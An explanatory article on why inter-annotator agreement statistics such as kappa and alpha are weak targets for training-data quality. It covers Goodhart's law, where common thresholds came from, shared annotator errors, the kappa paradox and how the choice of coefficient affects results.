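# Agreement statistics as quality targets for training data: how they mislead and how to check labels instead

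## What agreement statistics measure and what label quality means

A labelled dataset is a collection of items, such as comments, photographs or court transcripts, each with a label, such as "toxic" for a comment or "heron" for a photograph. Developers use labelled data to train and test machine learning models, and social scientists use it to count things in collections of text too large to read. The people or models that assign the labels, called annotators, make mistakes, and some well-known datasets contain a lot of them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites estimates that 5.8% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 23.9% in TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with the relations between the people and organisations they mention.

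Teams usually judge label quality by an agreement statistic. Two or more annotators label the same items separately, and the team calculates how often their labels match, generally correcting for matches expected by chance. This measures how consistently people label, not how correctly. The statistic is useful because consistency and correctness often go together, but a team that tries to raise it can make its labels more consistent but no more correct without noticing.

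### How a labelled dataset is made

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide annotation into four stages. Suppose a team wants 10,000 online comments labeled as toxic or not toxic. In the first stage, design, it collects the comments, decides whether annotators will judge single sentences or whole comments, and writes guidelines on what counts as toxic. In the second, it recruits annotators, perhaps trains them, and collects their labels. In the third, it assesses the quality of the labels. If the quality looks too low, the team revises the guidelines, retrains annotators or discards labels. Once the quality looks good enough, the team moves to the fourth stage, adjudication, where it combines the several labels for each comment into a final one, most often by majority vote.

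Klie and colleagues recommend annotating in batches and estimating quality after each one to decide what to change before the next. The choice of estimate matters a lot because guideline revisions and annotator retraining both depend on it.

A team annotating comments has no complete answer key to check its labels against. As Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that had the correct label for every comment would have no reason to annotate them. The team can instead ask experts to label a few hundred comments and treat those labels as correct, or "gold". But using experts takes time and money, and seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said such constraints kept them from doing so regularly. Agreement can be measured without experts or gold labels, as long as a second person labels each comment.

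The team therefore checks the labelling process, because it cannot check the labels directly. Artstein and Poesio explain the reasoning in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey of agreement measures in computational linguistics. They argue that if different annotators produce consistently similar results, they have probably absorbed a similar understanding of the guidelines and will keep labelling in the same way. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the shared understanding is a good one.

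### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose that annotators A and B have each labelled the same 100 comments, with this result:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **A: not toxic** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match. Here A and B match on 40 toxic and 40 non-toxic comments, so it is 80%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they could match on half the comments without reading any of them. Each annotator calls half the comments toxic. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "toxic" on a quarter of the comments and both say "not toxic" on another quarter.

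Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With the figures above, κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Chance would give 50 matches, and the annotators made 30 of the 50 additional matches that were possible. A kappa of 1 means that every label matches, 0 means as many matches as chance would give, and a negative value means fewer.

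The correction makes the most difference where one label is rare. In another set of 100 comments, A and B both mark 90 as not toxic, A alone marks five as toxic, and B alone marks the other five as toxic. Percent agreement rises to 90%. But each annotator marks 95 of the 100 comments as not toxic, so the expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is about −0.05. The low value is reasonable, since the two annotators did not agree on a single toxic comment. This effect also makes it hard to compare kappa between a dataset where toxicity is common and one where it is rare. Klie and colleagues list low kappas at near-perfect percent agreement among the features that make the statistic difficult to interpret.

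Kappa in this form covers two annotators who have labelled all the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more annotators, on the assumption that the team draws the annotators for each item at random from a pool. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the first table, Dₒ is 0.20 and Dₑ is very close to 0.50, so alpha is 0.60, practically the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Klie and colleagues recommend it for almost all circumstances. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published coefficients, many of them mathematically equivalent, and note that critics have attacked all of them for unrealistic assumptions.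 Kappa's weakness is its notion of chance, since real annotators don't assign labels at random in fixed proportions.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated labelling gives the same result, and validity is how well the labels capture the concept the team set out to record. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability with two thermometers. The mercury one, whose readings vary by 0.1°C either way, is more reliable than the infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4°C. If the factory had printed the mercury thermometer's scale two degrees too high, it would still be more reliable, but every reading would be wrong.

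The same thing can happen when two annotators, tired or in a hurry, label 100 comments for toxicity and each marks a comment toxic only if it contains a swear word. Thirty comments contain one. Both annotators mark those 30 toxic and the other 70 not toxic, so they agree on every item and kappa is 1. But 15 of the 30 are from friends swearing cheerfully at each other, and 15 of the 70 are politely worded threats, so 30 of each annotator's 100 labels are wrong. These are shared errors, meaning that both annotators made the same mistake on the same items for the same reason, so kappa counts them as agreement.

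Then a careful reader who labels every comment correctly replaces one of the two. The new pair agrees on 70 comments, the expected agreement is 0.58, and kappa falls from 1 to 0.29. The labels are much better, but a manager who looked only at kappa would conclude that the newcomer had made them worse.

The numbers are invented, but annotators do have this habit. Three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed attributed annotation errors to rules of thumb, such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords without reading it closely.

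Agreement is still useful evidence about label quality. When a comment has one right answer, two annotators who label it differently can't both be right, while two who give it the same label could both be right or both be wrong. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of a problem with the labels, which is why Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. Agreement is also quite strong evidence of correctness when annotators make mistakes independently, as they tend to with slips of attention, because they seldom make those mistakes on the same comments. The strength of that evidence depends on how many mistakes the annotators share, which kappa does not measure.

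Klie and colleagues point out that low agreement doesn't always mean poor labels either, since some subjective questions have no single right answer. Agreement between annotators is also only one part of reliability. Following the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, they count stability as another part, meaning whether similar items get similar labels early and late in a project. Kappa can miss a lack of stability, because if two annotators change how they label in the same way over three months, their kappa can stay high throughout.

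### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The gaps between agreement and correctness described so far were accidental, but a gap can also grow because someone is trying to raise the agreement statistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for measures of the money supply that had kept a steady relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, and set targets for them. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, describes the remark as a "humorous,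 throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on audit in British universities.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the idea more exactly. Someone can measure only a proxy for their goal, so they act on the proxy, for instance by accepting whatever scores above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal collapse. For a labelling team, the goal is correct labels and the proxy is kappa. The paper describes four mechanisms by which this can happen.

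Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy measure. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the top scorer probably has both a good true value and a lucky error. A team that tries out ten drafts of its guidelines on fifty comments each, and keeps the draft with the highest kappa, is partly selecting for easy comments. If the drafts' long-run kappas are normally distributed around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a trial on fifty comments adds normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, a draft that scored 0.80 in its trial will have a long-run kappa of about 0.64 on average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest variant to correct, because one can estimate the luck in advance and subtract it.

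Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing very high scores leads to cases where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind speed gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. In a labelling project, kappas between 0.4 and 0.7 may rise and fall with label quality because careful reading raises both, but two annotators who reach 0.99 on sarcastic comments are more likely to have found a keyword rule. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the extremal case, behaviour changes sharply, and the change is hard to predict from the familiar range.

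Causal Goodhart happens when the person in charge acts on a measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores without teaching the students anything. Similarly, a manager who lets annotators see each other's labels before they commit to their own will get a higher kappa because the annotators copy each other, but they will understand toxicity no better than before. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even when the manager perfectly understood how the measure originally related to the goal.

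Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which may be legend, is the colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. Annotators whose pay depends on matching the majority likewise have a reason to enter the label they expect others to choose, even if they would label the comment differently.

Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the categories in this list do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the law was about and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The distinctions are still useful to someone running a labelling project because the remedies differ. For example, a larger trial reduces the effect of luck in a regressional case but does nothing about copying.

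*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. In labelling, kappa rises in both cases, but the labels stay the same under the weak form and get worse under the strong one. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that optimisation can be counter-productive if very large gaps are not too rare. Errors that annotators share are a plausible source of large gaps in labelling. The swear-word pair had a perfect kappa even though 30% of their labels were wrong, so a team that picked its annotators by kappa would have picked them.

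### Whether teams really aim at agreement

Goodhart's law applies when there is pressure on a measure, so it is of little concern to a team that computes kappa once, records it and changes nothing. The broadest evidence on what teams do with agreement comes from Klie and colleagues, who collected 591 papers that introduced new text datasets. They found the papers through Papers With Code, a website that listed machine learning datasets alongside the papers behind them, and kept only those from leading computational linguistics venues. Of these papers, 277 used no manual annotation, 298 had people label or write text, and 16 had people only check a program's output. One of the three researchers coded every paper, in several passes that took more than 100 hours. Because there was only one coder, the survey has no agreement figure for its own coding, a shortcoming that the researchers acknowledge.

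Of the papers with human annotators, 156 (52%) reported at least one agreement measure. Only 18% reported an error rate from checking a set of labels directly, and 9% used control questions with known answers. About a third mentioned no way of estimating quality. Teams mostly used agreement to demonstrate the quality of a finished dataset, and sometimes to remove annotators or labels.

In 52% of cases (the same percentage by coincidence), the paper stated the agreement value without interpreting it. In another 27%, it attached a word such as "high" or "fair", frequently with no relation to the value; some papers called results below 0.3 reasonable. Only 5% compared their figure with that of an earlier study. The remaining 16% cited a published scale, but some applied it to the wrong statistic, or used Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which was published for tasks with two categories, on tasks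 with more. Several papers reported Cohen's kappa although more than two annotators had labelled each item. Seven used correlation coefficients, which stay at their maximum when one annotator scores everything exactly two points above the other. Others printed kappa as a percentage, which is easy to confuse with percent agreement. In the first table above, kappa is 60% and percent agreement is 80%. When a team computed agreement on only part of its data, the median sample was 200 items, and Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals.

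The way papers treat the figure suggests that they report it because a dataset paper is expected to, rather than to learn something from it. This doesn't prove that teams steer their annotation towards high agreement, and one of the survey's findings is evidence against it. The reported alphas rarely exceed 0.8, a common threshold for acceptable data, and most are below 0.67. If teams were pushing hard for high agreement and succeeding, more of the alphas would be high. The sample also leans towards popular datasets from selective venues, so Klie and colleagues consider their picture optimistic. They could also code only what the papers mentioned.

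Harvey and colleagues conducted ten hour-long interviews in November and December 2025. All ten interviewees held research roles in North America and had worked as annotators, and nine had also managed annotation projects. Four of the ten said that high agreement does not necessarily mean correct labels. Most of the managers still calculated agreement and tried to get it high, because they felt that third parties would often not accept the labels as valid without it. One interviewee, who had worked on more than ten projects, described "a gap between what is publishable" to a peer reviewer and what researchers ought to be doing.

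The interviews show how pressure for high agreement can affect the data, but not how often it does, because the researchers interviewed only ten people, chosen for their varied experience. One interviewee's team was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman's wanting sex. The speakers kept interrupting each other, and the annotators could not tell whether to code an exchange once or three times. The team decided to enlarge the unit of text because it expected agreement to rise. A remark made three times in an exchange then counted once, so the dataset no longer recorded the repetition. The interviewee herself said that a listener who hears such a remark five times takes more from it than one who hears it once.

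## Setting an agreement threshold: what a given value does and does not guarantee

A team that has to show reviewers an agreement figure can take a target from research on language data, which offers two thresholds, 0.67 and 0.8, and a set of verbal grades from "poor" to "almost perfect". The thresholds and the grades both began as rough guidance for other kinds of work, and a team can't work out from either how many of its labels are wrong.

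### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds 0.8 and 0.67 come from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which people code newspaper articles or broadcasts by hand and look for relationships between the codes. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, where he observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables in that field tend to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. He offered 0.67 much more tentatively, and in 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

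Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, brought the thresholds of 0.67 and 0.8 into computational linguistics. Dialogue researchers were then reporting agreement in at least four ways that could not be compared and did not account for chance, and she urged them to adopt kappa. She reported that content analysts generally regard kappa above 0.8 as good and allow tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. She added Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used. Poesio and Vieira (1998), in *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, cited her for the two limits but gave the lower one as 0.68. In 2008, Reidsma and Carletta wrote that their colleagues often regarded 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off".

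Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, introduced the verbal grades while working through a single example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. To have consistent words for such values, Landis and Koch called a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary" but found them useful for discussing the example. On this scale the neurologists' agreement was fair, although they disagreed about more than half of the patients.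 (The example had four classes, so Klie and colleagues are not quite right to describe the scale as one for two categories.)

Later writers changed the names of the grades and the boundaries between them. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text on the University of York's website, prints the scale beside a version by Altman, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good" and everything up to 0.20 is "poor". *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) cites a scale on which anything above 0.6 is almost perfect, but calls its own kappa of 0.68 "substantial". The same 0.68 can therefore be substantial, good, almost perfect or barely enough for tentative conclusions, depending on the scale a team cites. Some readers nevertheless treat a boundary between two grades as a pass mark. According to *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021),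 respectable journals typically expect at least 0.6, where Landis and Koch happened to divide "moderate" from "substantial".

### The case for a minimum

A minimum can still be useful, because it catches labels that are too inconsistent to be accurate. If every comment has a right answer, toxic or not toxic, then exactly one of two annotators is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of the comments, their error rates must average at least 15%, whatever caused the errors. The average is higher if both are wrong on some of the other comments.

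Psychologists have a similar argument for scores of any kind. Let an observed score X be the sum of a true score T and a random error E that is unrelated to anything else. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in X that comes from T, or Var(T) / Var(X). Now compare X with some criterion Y, such as a later outcome that the score should predict. The error adds to the variation in X but contributes nothing to its relationship with Y, so

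corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √ρ ≤ √ρ

A measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly reliable criterion cannot exceed about 0.63. Kappa can be used as the reliability here because, as Wong and colleagues note, it equals the Pearson correlation between two annotators' labels when there are two labels and both annotators use each label at the same rate. In that case, a kappa of 0.67 limits the correlation to 0.82, and a kappa of 0.8 limits it to 0.89.

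The same reasoning explains Krippendorff's remark about insignificant correlations. When a researcher has coded both variables by hand, errors in each coding weaken the correlation. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of each coding's reliability. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both codings have a reliability of 0.8, the researcher will see about 0.4. If both have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from no relationship in a sample of 60 articles. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore reasonable for someone looking for correlations.

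The square root is only an upper bound, however, and the actual correlation can be far lower. In the earlier example, the two annotators who judged toxicity by swear words had a kappa of 1, so the bound allowed a perfect correlation between their labels and real toxicity, but the actual correlation was 0.29. The gap arose because their errors followed a shared rule, while the derivation assumes that errors are random.

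A minimum can also be too strict, because it applies to one annotator's labels and most teams merge several. If annotators err independently, averaging the labels of k annotators raises the reliability from ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) (the Spearman–Brown formula). Five annotators whose kappa is 0.45 would fail every threshold mentioned so far, but the average of their labels has a reliability of 0.80.

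A fixed minimum would rule out nearly all labels on subjective questions. Wong and colleagues put typical agreement coefficients at 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity and 0.3 to 0.5 for users' preferences between products. They propose comparing a coefficient with the results when different people repeat the same task, and tried this on four million judgements of facial expressions from annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. They pair each annotator in one city with annotators in another, calculate a kappa across the two groups, and divide it by the geometric mean of the kappas within each group. If the kappa is 0.3 both within each city and across the two, the ratio is 1, and the two groups judge faces the same way on average, however much individuals vary. If the kappa across the cities is only 0.15, the ratio is 0.5, and people in the two cities read faces differently. The ratio is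 more informative than comparing a coefficient with a fixed minimum such as 0.6, but a mistake that both groups make would also raise it.

### Two ways to reach 90.5% agreement

For a label with two values, it is possible to calculate how much a shared mistake matters. Suppose that annotators A and B each label a proportion a of the comments correctly. Record a 1 for A on each comment that A gets wrong and a 0 on each that A gets right, and do the same for B. Let c be the covariance of these two records, which is the extra share of comments on which both are wrong, over and above the share that independent errors would produce. Then

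P(both wrong) = (1 − a)² + c

The share that both get right is everything except the comments that at least one of them gets wrong:

P(both right) = 1 − 2(1 − a) + P(both wrong) = a² + c

With only two labels to choose from, two annotators who are both wrong have chosen the same wrong label, so they agree. Adding the two lines gives

agreement = a² + (1 − a)² + 2c

If each annotator is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. A team that wants 90.5% can get there by raising accuracy to 95% with the errors still independent. It can also leave accuracy at 90% and raise c from 0 to 0.0425. For 10,000 comments the three situations look like this:

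| | 90% accurate, independent errors | 95% accurate, independent errors | 90% accurate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 9,025 | 8,525 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 25 | 525 |
| Labels differ | 1,800 | 950 | 950 |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa, if half the comments are toxic | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wrong labels in the agreed subset | 1.2% | 0.3% | 5.8% |

(The kappas assume that annotators are as likely to miss a toxic comment as to mark a harmless one toxic.)

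If the team sends every disagreement to an expert who always decides correctly, the finished dataset contains only the errors on which A and B agreed. Moving from the first column to the second cuts these errors from 100 to 25. Moving from the first column to the third produces the same rise in kappa, from just below the lower threshold to just above the higher one, but raises the errors from 100 to 525. The team also pays for fewer expert decisions, so every figure it is likely to be watching improves. This is a case of the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing the measure harms the goal.

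Changing to another agreement coefficient would not reveal the difference. The second and third columns have the same number of comments that both A and B label "toxic", the same number that both label "not toxic", and the same number of disagreements in each direction, so any coefficient calculated from those counts is the same for both. To tell the two situations apart, the team needs information from a source other than A and B. An expert who relabels 100 of the comments on which A and B agree has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error in the third situation, and about a one in four chance in the second.

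Krippendorff's conditions for measuring reliability aim to keep c low. His *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text analysis program, requires coders to work independently, using only the same written instructions. Choosing coders who know each other well, letting them discuss how to read the instructions, or settling doubts by consensus gives what he calls "deceptively higher" agreement. A threshold of 0.8 means less when a team ignores these conditions, and a team that has just missed the threshold has a reason to ignore them.

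### When one label is rare

Kappa's sensitivity to rare labels can move the same annotators from one side of a threshold to the other. Take two annotators who are each 95% accurate on toxic and on harmless comments alike, with independent errors. They agree on 90.5% of comments whatever the mixture. If half the comments are toxic, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are toxic, each annotator marks 9.5% of the comments toxic, made up of 4.75% that really are and 4.75% that are not. The expected agreement is then 0.095² + 0.905² = 0.828, and

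κ = (0.905 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.45

The two people work just as carefully on the mostly harmless collection, but their agreement rating drops from "almost perfect" to "moderate". To reach 0.8, they need to be a little under 95% accurate on the mixed collection and almost 99% accurate on the mostly harmless one.

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels, although statisticians call this the kappa paradox and many treat it as a defect in kappa. When 5% of comments are toxic, half of the comments each annotator marks as toxic are harmless, even though 95% of all labels are correct. This is a problem for someone who needs a collection of toxic comments, but it may not matter to someone removing a few bad comments from a large harmless collection.

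The effect also gives a team an easy way to raise its kappa. The team can measure agreement on a sample chosen to contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones and report 0.81, then have the same annotators label a stream of comments where their kappa is 0.45. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know how the team chose the sample will assume that 0.81 describes the finished dataset.

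### Choosing the coefficient after seeing the labels

Two respected agreement coefficients can differ widely on the same labels. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined whether test questions translated from English measure the same thing as questions written in the language itself. Three professional annotators per language judged whether each of 100 questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The Danish questions came from the official tests for citizenship and residence permits, so the majority answered yes for 97 of the 100. All three annotators agreed on 84 questions. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.88.

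These figures fit together in only one way. The annotators must have agreed that 82 questions needed local knowledge and that two did not, and split two to one on the other 16. Averaged over pairs of annotators, agreement was 89.3%. For Fleiss' kappa, the agreement expected by chance is about 86%, because one label makes up 92% of the judgements. AC1 takes the expected agreement for two labels to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of judgements that use one of them. Here that is about 14%. So

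Fleiss' kappa = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) ≈ 0.25

AC1 = (0.893 − 0.142) / (1 − 0.142) ≈ 0.88

Both coefficients are correct. AC1 is high because the annotators seldom disagreed. Kappa is low because, of the 18 questions that at least one annotator said needed no local knowledge, all three said so about only two. The labels are good evidence that Danish citizenship questions generally need local knowledge, but poor evidence about which ones don't. Thellmann and colleagues report both coefficients with the percentage, and give a 95% confidence interval for kappa of −0.05 to 0.51. The interval is wide because kappa depends mostly on a handful of questions.

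The choice of coefficient can change which language's labels look worst. Of the five languages in the study, Danish had the lowest kappa, but Norwegian had the lowest AC1, at 0.60, and its annotators were unanimous on only 65% of questions. In Estonian, where 22 questions needed local knowledge and 78 did not, the two coefficients are close, at 0.83 and 0.91. The choice therefore matters most when one label is rare.

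A team that has missed its threshold can switch to a more favorable coefficient. In the earlier example, A and B labeled 100 comments and never both marked the same one toxic. Their percent agreement was 90% and their kappa was −0.05. For the same labels, AC1 is 0.89, and Bennett's S, an older coefficient that assumes all labels are equally likely by chance, is 0.80. Without changing any labels, the team can replace a figure worse than chance with one that passes the strictest common threshold, and can cite the kappa paradox as its reason. That reason may be sound, which makes it hard for a reviewer to object.

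Researchers can choose from many agreement coefficients. Wong and colleagues cite a 1988 comparison of 43 measures. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, complained that the proposals leave researchers unsure which to use, and proposed alpha as a single standard for everyone. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, instead recommends matching the coefficient to the task, and notes that some studies with very uneven labels now report AC1 alongside kappa. A common standard would make it harder to pick a favourable figure, but alpha, like kappa, falls when one label is rare, so it would not suit every use.

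A team can protect itself by writing down the coefficient, the minimum and the sampling method before labeling starts. It can also report other coefficients and how often each annotator used each label, so that readers can check whether the choice of coefficient made a difference. Reporting a confidence interval discourages reading too much into small gaps. With two equally common labels and 90% agreement on 200 comments (the median sample size in Klie and colleagues' survey), kappa is 0.80 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to distinguish a team just above the minimum from one just below it.

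### What a kappa of 0.8 leaves in the agreed subset

Annotators can make the same errors without copying each other or sharing a bad habit, because some items are much harder than others. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) gives a simple model of this, which divides items into easy ones, on which all annotators give the same label, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin. A team would like to keep only the easy items as its gold standard, but it can't see which ones they are. Any item that annotators disagree on must be hard, but they also agree on some hard items by chance.

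Suppose that two annotators label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often, and disagree on 100. Kappa is 0.8. Two fair coins match half the time, so for every hard item that shows up as a disagreement there should be about one more hidden among the 900 agreements. That makes about 100 hidden hard items, or 11% of the agreed subset. The number could be higher by bad luck. If p is the probability that the annotators agree on a hard item, then h hard items produce exactly d disagreements with probability

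C(h, d) × (1 − p)ᵈ × pʰ⁻ᵈ

where C(h, d) is the number of ways to choose d items out of h. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman treat every possible h as equally likely beforehand, and use the observed d to work out which values of h remain plausible. With p = 0.5 and d = 100, there is a more than 5% chance that up to 125 of the agreements are coin flips. At 95% confidence they put the noise in the agreed subset at up to 13.8%.

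They also calculate that, for the agreed subset to be 95% free of noise with 95% confidence, two annotators can disagree on at most 33 of the 1,000 items, which means a kappa of 0.93. Real projects seldom reach that level of agreement. In an experiment from Poesio and Vieira's 1998 study, which had adopted Carletta's thresholds, two annotators disagreed on 121 of 992 phrases, and under the model, up to 15% of the rest could be noise.

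Noise here means labels that came from a coin flip. If the items have right answers, half of those labels will be right by luck, so 11% noise means that about 5.6% of the agreed labels are wrong. The general formula for agreement gives the same result. With 800 easy items and 200 coin flips, each annotator is right on 90% of the items. Both are wrong on 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so c is 0.04 and agreement is 0.82 + 0.08 = 90%. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over all the items, the same kappa of 0.8 would leave only 0.3% of the agreed labels wrong. Two honest annotators who never speak to each other can therefore be close to the bad case in the earlier table just because they find the same items difficult.

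The model also gives kappa a concrete meaning. Let there be e easy items and h hard ones, and let q be the probability that two annotators agree by chance, which is taken to be the same for both kinds of item. They agree on all the easy items and on a share q of the hard ones, so

pₒ = (e + qh) / (e + h)

Putting this into the formula for kappa, with q as the expected agreement, gives

κ = (pₒ − q) / (1 − q) = e / (e + h)

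If annotators agree on every easy item and guess at random on the rest, kappa is the share of easy items, and a kappa of 0.8 means that they guessed on a fifth of the dataset. This interpretation works best when both labels are about equally common. Otherwise, kappa tends to understate the share of easy items.

With more annotators, a dataset can have a lower kappa but less noise in the items they all agree on. Five people flipping coins all agree only one time in sixteen, so if five annotators label 1,000 items and all agree on 660, very few of those 660 can be hard items on which they guessed. Kappa depends on how the annotators split on the other 340. It is 0.73 if every split is four to one, 0.59 if every split is three to two, and about 0.64 in the mixture that coin flipping would most likely produce. A team following the usual rule would discard the whole dataset at 0.64, because it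 is below 0.67. But the 660 unanimous items contain at most 5% noise at 95% confidence, compared with 13.8% for the pair that reached 0.8. Even a third annotator helps a good deal. If 800 of the items are easy, three people would most likely all agree on 850, with at most 7.7% noise.

This comparison covers only the items each group agreed on. The five annotators left 340 items unsettled, compared with 100 for the pair, and cost two and a half times as much. Still, the example shows that a kappa threshold is useful only if the team sets it based on how many people label each item and how it will handle disagreements.

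A small difference between two classifiers tested on the agreed items may also be due to label noise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if the two are equally good on the easy items and up to 125 of the 900 test labels are coin flips, they could differ by as many as 35 correct answers through chance alone. That limit comes from a very conservative inequality. A normal approximation, which they allow for large samples, lowers it to about 16, still nearly 2% of the test set.

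Some evidence supports the coin flips. When the two researchers and a colleague asked people to revisit their markings of metaphors after four to eight weeks, the annotators retracted some of them, as one would expect if they had been unsure the first time. But the model is simple, as the two researchers acknowledge. Real items have more than two degrees of difficulty, and annotators make mistakes on easy ones. A more serious limitation for quality control is that the model assumes annotators are right when they agree on an easy item. Two people who apply the same wrong keyword rule never disagree, so the model would classify every item as easy and estimate almost no noise. Adding annotators who used the same rule would not help, since p would stay close to 1. The 13.8% is a reasonable warning about difficult items, but it leaves out mistakes from a shared misunderstanding.

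### Random and patterned errors in training data

Most teams now use labels to train and test classifiers, and seldom to look for correlations between two hand-coded variables, so Krippendorff's reason for 0.8 no longer applies directly. Reidsma and Carletta ran a simulation to find out what kappa indicates about labels used for classifiers. The correct labels are known in a simulation, so the researchers could compare a classifier's apparent accuracy with its real accuracy.

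The researchers generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that took one of five values. The labels were roughly equally common, at 17% to 25% each. Across eight versions of the data, the feature ranged from a weak to a very strong predictor of the label. The researchers then altered some of the labels to imitate a human annotator, in 200 versions that covered kappas from 0 to 1. They calculated each kappa by comparing this simulated annotator with a second one that made the same number of mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with altered labels. They then tested it on the remaining 1,000, first against the altered labels, as a real team would have to, and then against the correct ones.

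The simulated annotators made one of two kinds of error. When the mistakes were random, the network learned the true relationship even at very low kappas, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. It often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong, so it scored higher against the correct labels than against the altered ones. A team that required a kappa of 0.67 would have discarded usable data. If it had kept the data and tested against the altered labels, it would have underestimated its classifier's performance.

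Other annotators overused one label, the least common of the five. The network learned this bias along with the real relationship. When the researchers tested it on labels with the same bias, the annotator's mistakes counted as correct when the network repeated them, and below a certain kappa its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. That kappa was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. It was in the range the field considered tolerable when the relationship was strong or moderate, and it could be above 0.8 when the relationship was weak. With a weak relationship, a team could therefore pass the strict threshold of 0.8 and still overstate its classifier's accuracy.

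| Annotators' errors | Accuracy against the annotators' labels | Kappa at which problems begin |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Lower than real accuracy | The network still learns at very low kappas |
| Overuse of one label | Higher than real accuracy below a turning point | About 0.55 with a very strong relationship, possibly above 0.8 with a weak one |

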